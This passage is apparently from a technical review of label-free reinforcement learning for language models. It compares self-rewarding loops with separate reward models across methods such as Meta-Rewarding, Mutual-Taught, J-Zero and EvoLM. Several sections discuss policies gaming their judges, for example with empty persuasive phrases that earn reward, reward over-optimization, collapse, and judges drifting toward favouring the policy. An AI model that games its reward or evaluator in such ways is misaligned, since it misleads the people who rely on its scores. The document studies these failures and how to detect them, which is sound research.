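The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few labels worked. Suppose an honest solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and an empty but persuasive one gets 0.99. The persuasive solution earns only about 0.04 more reward. If the judge detects that its answer is wrong, the probability might fall to 0.001, and the solution would earn about 6.9 less than the honest one. That loss on one checked prompt would outweigh the gains on about 165 unchecked ones.

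Wang and colleagues found that labels for a random 20 percent of questions did not prevent collapse when the reward came from votes. Labels may help less here because a wrong vote is often a mistake about one question, and a label for another question may not correct it. A persuasive phrase is the same habit on every prompt, so catching it on a few prompts can discourage it on all of them. Wang and colleagues also used harder problems than GSM8K, which probably meant more wrong votes.

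They therefore looked for the questions where a label would help most. They measured this by the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages, one calculated from the true answer and the other from the vote. By this measure, a label is most useful when the right answer appears among the attempts but is outvoted. Suppose five of eight attempts at the rectangle problem give 120 and three give the right answer, 144. Training on the vote makes the wrong answers more likely and the right ones less likely. The true label reverses the sign of every advantage, so the distance is 5.7, the largest possible for eight attempts. If none of the attempts were right, the true label would give them all the same reward, GRPO would learn nothing from them, and the distance would be 2.8.

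Calculating this distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's attempts. Their method, CARE, keeps the votes that look reliable, requests labels where it expects the largest distance, and drops the remaining questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
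|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE's advantage comes partly from dropping votes that look unreliable, and not only from choosing better questions. Runs that picked questions to label at random improved when Wang and colleagues left out all the votes and trained only on the true labels. Bad pseudo-labels can evidently cancel the benefit of good labels, so a loop may learn more if some of its data is removed.

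### Stopping early and staying close to the start

Early stopping prevents a late collapse only if there is a reliable signal for when to stop. Rentschler and Roberts suggest using accuracy on validation questions, which requires known answers. Mutual-Taught instead stops when its own reward model no longer prefers the new policy clearly enough, but this test would miss cases where the reward model and policy agree and are both wrong. Early stopping also doesn't fix the judge's weakness, so the next run can exploit it.

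The early signs appear in the training labels. Wang and colleagues saw the accuracy of the votes decline before performance did, and Pu and colleagues saw the reward diverge from true accuracy while test scores still looked normal. In mathematics or coding, a few hundred training questions with known answers could reveal these signs, as long as the answers aren't used to compute the reward. For open-ended answers, people would have to compare samples from time to time.

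A KL penalty for leaving the starting model offers limited protection. In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. With $\beta = 0.01$, this factor is $e^{100}$, far too large for the starting model's probabilities to matter. Pu and colleagues used this weight in all their runs, including those that collapsed. GRPO complicates the calculation because it rescales the rewards but not the penalty, so the penalty's effect changes as the answers become more alike. A much larger weight would keep the policy close to the starting model, but it would also limit improvement and preserve that model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting model.

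Outside evaluation can detect all three failures if the evaluator doesn't share the judge's weakness. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, most of the four judges accepted the same empty phrases, so a single extra language model is a limited check. Repeatedly using the same evaluator to choose checkpoints also selects for whatever it overrates.

### Safety, self-preference and values

These experiments on label-free training mostly measured accuracy. None tested whether the model became more likely to help with harmful requests, whether its judge increasingly favoured the model's answers over equally good ones from other models, or whether the values the model expressed changed from round to round. Rentschler and Roberts warn that rewards from model judgments could amplify biases and entrench prevailing norms, but did not measure either effect.

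Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding runs on safety questions come closest. The smallest model collapsed, which shows that safety can get much worse in such a loop. But one overall rating doesn't reveal whether a model refuses too little, refuses too much or writes badly.

Accuracy on the training task can also miss side effects. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH questions, using the model's own votes as labels, its MATH500 score rose from 39.2 to 46.8 percent, but its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 57.3 to 48.0 percent. Training on the known answers instead lowered IFEval to 47.5 percent, so the drop probably came from training only on mathematics rather than from the self-made labels.

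Rewarding a model according to its own judgment can improve the behaviour being judged but seriously damage another. Rentschler and Roberts also added a reward for answers that the model itself judged to be supported by a given text. This raised accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness to a text from 61.8 to 70.4 percent, compared with training on known answers alone. But accuracy on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require arithmetic, fell from 50.7 to 24.2 percent.

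Researchers could test for these changes by giving every saved version of a model the same harmful requests and questions about values, and having people grade a sample of the answers. They could measure self-preference by having each version of the judge compare the policy's answers with answers from other models that people had rated equally good. If the judge's preference for the policy's answers grew from round to round, it would be drifting towards the policy even if accuracy stayed the same.

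## Separate reward model and self-rewarding compared

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two designs, training the same policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with several methods. In Meta-Rewarding, the policy graded its own answers and also trained as a judge. In iterative DPO, a separate, frozen reward model, FsfairX, ranked the answers. In Mutual-Taught, they retrained FsfairX between two policy updates. They also tried a single round of DPO with the frozen FsfairX.

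| Method | Judge | Policy updates | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mean length on AlpacaEval (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0 | 23.1% | 20.6% | 1,899 |
| Meta-Rewarding | The policy itself | 3 | 37.5% | 27.9% | 1,868 |
| DPO, one round | Separate, frozen | 1 | 44.3% | 33.1% | 1,945 |
| Iterative DPO | Separate, frozen | 3 | 47.2% | 34.7% | 1,930 |
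| Mutual-Taught | Separate, updated | 2 | 54.1% | 38.4% | 2,177 |

### Most of the lead came from a frozen reward model

Mutual-Taught finished 16.6 points ahead of Meta-Rewarding on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.5 points ahead on Arena-Hard. Iterative DPO, which kept its reward model frozen, beat Meta-Rewarding by 9.7 and 6.8 points, respectively. The remaining 6.9 and 3.7 points came with Mutual-Taught's reward model update and its safeguards. One round of DPO with the frozen reward model was enough to beat three rounds of Meta-Rewarding.

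Shi and colleagues' re-run of Meta-Rewarding seems to have been fair. They used different data, with grading examples written by GPT-4o and prompts from UltraFeedback. Their version scored 37.5 percent after three iterations, slightly better than the 35.5 percent in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The original reached 39.4 percent after a fourth iteration, still well below iterative DPO. The re-run is also a rare independent check on a self-rewarding method, and it roughly reproduced the original gains.

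GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks, with no human evaluation. If FsfairX was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings, some of its advantage could come from scoring answers the way GPT-4 does. Mutual-Taught's answers were also 13 percent longer than iterative DPO's on AlpacaEval and 19 percent longer on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval scores in the table correct for length, but Shi and colleagues report no such correction for Arena-Hard.

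### What updating the reward model added

The reward model update may not explain all of the last 6.9 points. Shi and colleagues describe checkpoint selection only for Mutual-Taught, so the other methods probably didn't use it. They also gave iterative DPO a lower learning rate because its last round had made the policy worse. Choosing an earlier checkpoint might have avoided this. But Mutual-Taught had one disadvantage, since its policy trained on about 40,000 prompts while the other methods used all 60,000.

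The scores after the first policy update suggest that the other differences mattered. Both methods had used the original FsfairX up to then, but Mutual-Taught scored 38.4 percent and iterative DPO scored 33.6. In the second update, Mutual-Taught gained 15.7 points with the retrained reward model, while iterative DPO gained 9.8. The new reward model can directly explain only the extra 5.9 points, and whatever produced the 4.8-point lead in the first update may have contributed to those too. On Arena-Hard, Mutual-Taught led by 3.6 points after the first update, almost as much as its final lead.

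Two of the ablations suggest that the reward model played a larger role. Removing both safeguards lowered the score by at most 2.1 points, so they explain only part of the 6.9-point gap. Retraining the reward model only on self-labelled pairs reduced the policy's AlpacaEval score to about 47.8, almost the same as iterative DPO's. This suggests that the old-and-new pairs helped considerably, although training on its own labels might also have made the reward model worse than the frozen original. A cleaner test would freeze the reward model and keep Mutual-Taught's other settings.

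No other group appears to have repeated this comparison, and Shi and colleagues give one score per method, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Other comparisons of separate judges and self-judging

A separate reward model doesn't always beat self-judging. In the original Meta-Rewarding experiment, scores from Starling-RM-34B worked less well than the model's own grades. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a frozen outside judge made little difference to the length-controlled win rates.

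Results for SPPO (self-play preference optimization), another iterative method with a frozen reward model, also differ between papers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists SPPO at 38.8 percent and Meta-Rewarding at 39.4. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, SPPO reached 46.4 percent and Meta-Rewarding 37.5. They probably used FsfairX to score SPPO's answers, so a different reward model may explain SPPO's higher score.

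In Lu and colleagues' URPO experiments, a single model acting as both policy and judge also did better on AlpacaEval 2 than a policy trained with a separate, frozen reward model. The URPO model had trained on preference data, whereas Meta-Rewarding's judge was initially trained on only a small set of grading examples. The quality of the judge and of its initial training therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it shares the policy's parameters.

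### Updated and frozen judges in J-Zero

Chu and colleagues tested the effect of judge updates more directly by running J-Zero with and without them. They did this with reward models of two sizes and the same 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Judge | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 | 34.54 |
| 8B, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 | 37.59 |
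| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 | 35.82 |
| 3B, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 | 37.48 |

The policy's overall score started at about 27.2. Training with the frozen 8B judge added 7.3 points, and updating the judge added another 3.1. As in Mutual-Taught, a good frozen judge provided most of the gain. With both judges, updates helped more on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones.

The runs with the frozen and updated 8B judges performed similarly for three iterations. The frozen-judge run then levelled off, while the other continued to improve through the tenth iteration. Chu and colleagues think the policy had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit if the policy had begun to exploit the judge. Training with the frozen 3B judge produced a better overall score than training with the frozen 8B judge, so a larger judge doesn't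 necessarily allow more improvement.

Updating the judge on role pairs alone improved the overall score by 1.4 points compared with keeping it frozen, and updating it on subtask pairs alone improved the score by 2.1 points. The benefit is therefore less likely to have come from one lucky choice of labels.

Updating a judge can also do harm, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment with corrupted grades, although in Cooper it prevented a collapse. J-Zero and Cooper train the judge on labels that don't depend on its current grades. Ordinary self-rewarding has no such labels, so nothing corrects the judge if its grading gets worse.

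### Training the judge first or alongside the policy

In EvoLM, a small frozen judge applies rubrics that the model writes. Li and colleagues compared training the rubric writer and the policy in alternation with training the rubric writer first and then freezing it. The alternating version averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks, and the better sequential version averaged 68.3 percent.

Part of this one-point difference comes from the training pairs. The joint version compared current answers with earlier ones, which is impossible while the policy is frozen. The other two pair types work in both settings:

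| Pairs for training the rubric writer | Trained jointly | Trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Current and earlier answers | 69.3% | – |
| Answers to the real and an inferred question | 68.6% | 68.0% |
| Answers written with and without a rubric | 68.6% | 68.3% |

When the type of pair was the same, joint training was ahead by only 0.6 and 0.3 points, too little to show that it helps. Its main advantage may be that it allows comparisons with earlier answers.

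Joint training also added little for other models. OLMo-3-7B averaged 64.0 percent with joint training and 63.9 percent when an untrained copy wrote the rubrics. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 43.8 and 42.2 percent. The largest gain was 25.1 points on IFEval, but MMLU fell by 20.0 points. The comparison policy had also collapsed to 0.2 percent on AlpacaEval, which makes the difference in averages harder to interpret.

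### One set of parameters or two

Li and colleagues also compared a single model that both answered questions and wrote rubrics with two separate models of the same size. Both averaged 69.3 percent across twelve benchmarks. The single model was 6.7 points better on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, so the separate models were about 0.6 points better on average across the other eleven.

The separate rubric writer was slightly more accurate than the shared model, scoring 48.4 percent on RewardBench 2 compared with 46.0 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared model may write criteria that its own answers already satisfy. If so, this did not visibly harm the policy.

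These results suggest that one model can fill both roles without losing quality. But they don't test full self-rewarding, because a frozen third model scored the answers in both versions. The shared model could influence the criteria but not how the frozen model applied them.

Sharing one model between both roles may also work less well for weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8 percent when it learned to write its own rubrics and 46.9 percent when a frozen, already trained Qwen3-8B wrote them. Li and colleagues think the two roles may interfere in Llama, but the Qwen model could instead have written better rubrics. Shi and colleagues also argue that self-judging needs a strong base model or special training in grading. A separate judge lets a weaker policy learn from a better evaluator.

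### An accurate reward model that produced the weakest policy

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with Skywork-RM-V2, a conventional frozen reward model. It was by far the most accurate judge they tested, scoring 86.4 percent on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0 percent for EvoLM's rubrics and small judge. But the policy trained with Skywork averaged 59.7 percent, the lowest score in the main comparison and 9.6 points below EvoLM's.

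Two benchmarks account for more than half of this gap. The Skywork policy scored 47.9 percent on HumanEval+, compared with 86.2 for EvoLM, and 56.4 percent on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, compared with 82.3. On MBPP+, another coding benchmark, it was only 2.3 points behind, so a general loss of coding ability doesn't explain its HumanEval+ score. A change in how it presented its code could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't analyse the failed answers. It also omits the untrained policy's scores, so we can't tell whether training with Skywork made the policy worse or just failed to improve it.

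Li and colleagues attribute the result to over-optimization and argue that fixed criteria cannot adapt to a changing policy. Over-optimization is plausible, since a benchmark of fixed answers can miss it. But freezing the judge can't be the whole explanation, because policies trained with frozen rubric writers scored between 66.7 and 68.3 percent, including one that used an untrained Qwen3-8B.

A frozen reward model from the same Skywork family also worked reasonably well in J-Zero. J-Zero trained the policy for at most 150 steps, compared with 500 in EvoLM, and used a KL penalty ten times as strong. It also started from a base model, which had more room to improve, and converted the judge's scores to numbers between 0 and 1. Any of these differences could have delayed or hidden over-optimization.

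EvoLM's experiments also show that a judge's benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the policy trained with it will perform. Judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 22.1 to 67.6 percent accuracy on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them all scored between 66.5 and 69.3. The second-smallest judge produced the best policy. Researchers comparing two judges for use in a training loop therefore need to train a policy with each.

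### What each method starts with

None of these loops asks people for new labels, but each depends on earlier human work or other models:

| Method | Starting policy | Starting judge | Source of prompts | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers | The policy, after training on 1,630 grading examples filtered by human rankings | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Claude 2 compared checkpoints |
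| Meta-Rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The policy, after training on the same grading examples | Llama 2-Chat 70B | None reported |
| Mutual-Taught | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FsfairX, an existing reward model | UltraFeedback, about 60,000 prompts | None reported |
| J-Zero | Qwen3 base models | Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model | The task writer, guided by a list of task types and two examples | Benchmark scores decided when to stop |
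| EvoLM | Qwen3-8B | The policy writes rubrics, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B applies them | The Tulu 3 collection, about 271,000 prompts | None reported |

"Without human labels" therefore describes only the training loop. Yuan and colleagues started with a few thousand human examples, while Mutual-Taught and J-Zero started with reward models already trained on preference data. EvoLM uses no conventional reward model, but it started with two models already trained to follow instructions.

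In Shi and colleagues' comparison, FsfairX differs from Meta-Rewarding's judge in its training data as well as its parameters, so the 9.7-point advantage of iterative DPO may largely reflect what FsfairX had learned about preferences. A fairer test would train a reward model and a self-judge on the same preference comparisons, then use each to train the same policy. The current results show that adding a good reward model helps, but not that separate parameters are better.

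The distinction may matter less to a developer. Someone who already has a reliable reward model can use it without collecting more labels. In a language or specialist field without one, a few thousand grading examples may be easier to obtain than a large preference dataset.

### Memory and computation

Sharing parameters between the policy and the judge saves memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter judge take up about 16 gigabytes, and training it requires several times more. Li and colleagues report that using one model for both roles halved memory requirements. The saving is smaller in loops based on DPO, because they can score all the answers first and unload the judge before training the policy. GRPO needs scores for new answers at every step, so the judge must stay available.

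According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO is more prone to length bias and to overfitting noisy data because it lacks the smoothing effect of a separate reward model. This concern applies most directly to DICE and CREAM, which use DPO's implicit reward to rank answers, and less to models that write out their grades.

Self-rewarding may use less memory but much more computation, because written grades take longer to produce than numerical scores. The judge's work for each policy-training prompt differs widely:

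| Method | Work for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 12 written grades (4 answers, 3 grades each) |
| Meta-Rewarding | 77 written grades (7 answers, 11 grades each), plus up to 110 comparisons of grades in the first two iterations |
| Mutual-Taught | 5 numerical scores |
| EvoLM | 1 written rubric and 8 scores from a small judge |

For 5,000 prompts, Meta-Rewarding's judge writes about 385,000 grades in one iteration. Mutual-Taught's reward model gives about 100,000 scores for 20,000 prompts, and each score takes a single pass through the model. But Mutual-Taught also requires generating another 40,000 answers for the old-and-new pairs, testing several checkpoints and training a second model.

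Better labels can also require generating more text. J-Zero generates six to eight pieces of text for each subtask pair, which yields one label. These include the solutions to three to five parts.

The reported hardware doesn't show which design needs less computation. Shi and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors, Chu and colleagues used eight newer processors, and Li and colleagues used 64 H100s. The papers don't give comparable running times, and none compares the two designs with equal computation.

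### Inspecting the judge and limiting shared errors

A conventional reward model gives only a score, so people must infer what it rewards from many examples. A self-rewarding model also writes a justification, which is easier to check, although the stated reason may not be what determined the score. EvoLM's rubrics are the easiest to inspect because the judge scores answers against the written criteria. For example, a reader can check the expected answer in the rubric for the rectangle problem.

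A separate reward model is easier to control because researchers can freeze it, restore an earlier version or replace it without changing the policy. Mutual-Taught, for example, restarts each reward model update from the original FsfairX. A self-rewarding loop can also keep an old copy of the model as a frozen judge, but storing this second model removes much of the memory saving.

A judge with separate parameters may also share fewer of the policy's errors, but this isn't guaranteed. Mutual-Taught's policy and its reward model, FsfairX, are both based on Llama 3, and each update trains the reward model to score the policy's newer answers above its older ones. In J-Zero's main experiments, the judge and policy come from different model families, which may make their initial mistakes less alike.

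None of these comparisons measured how often the policy and judge made the same mistake. Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers by counting how often each judge prefers the policy's wrong answer to a correct one. Repeating the count after every round would show whether shared errors increase faster in one design than in the other.
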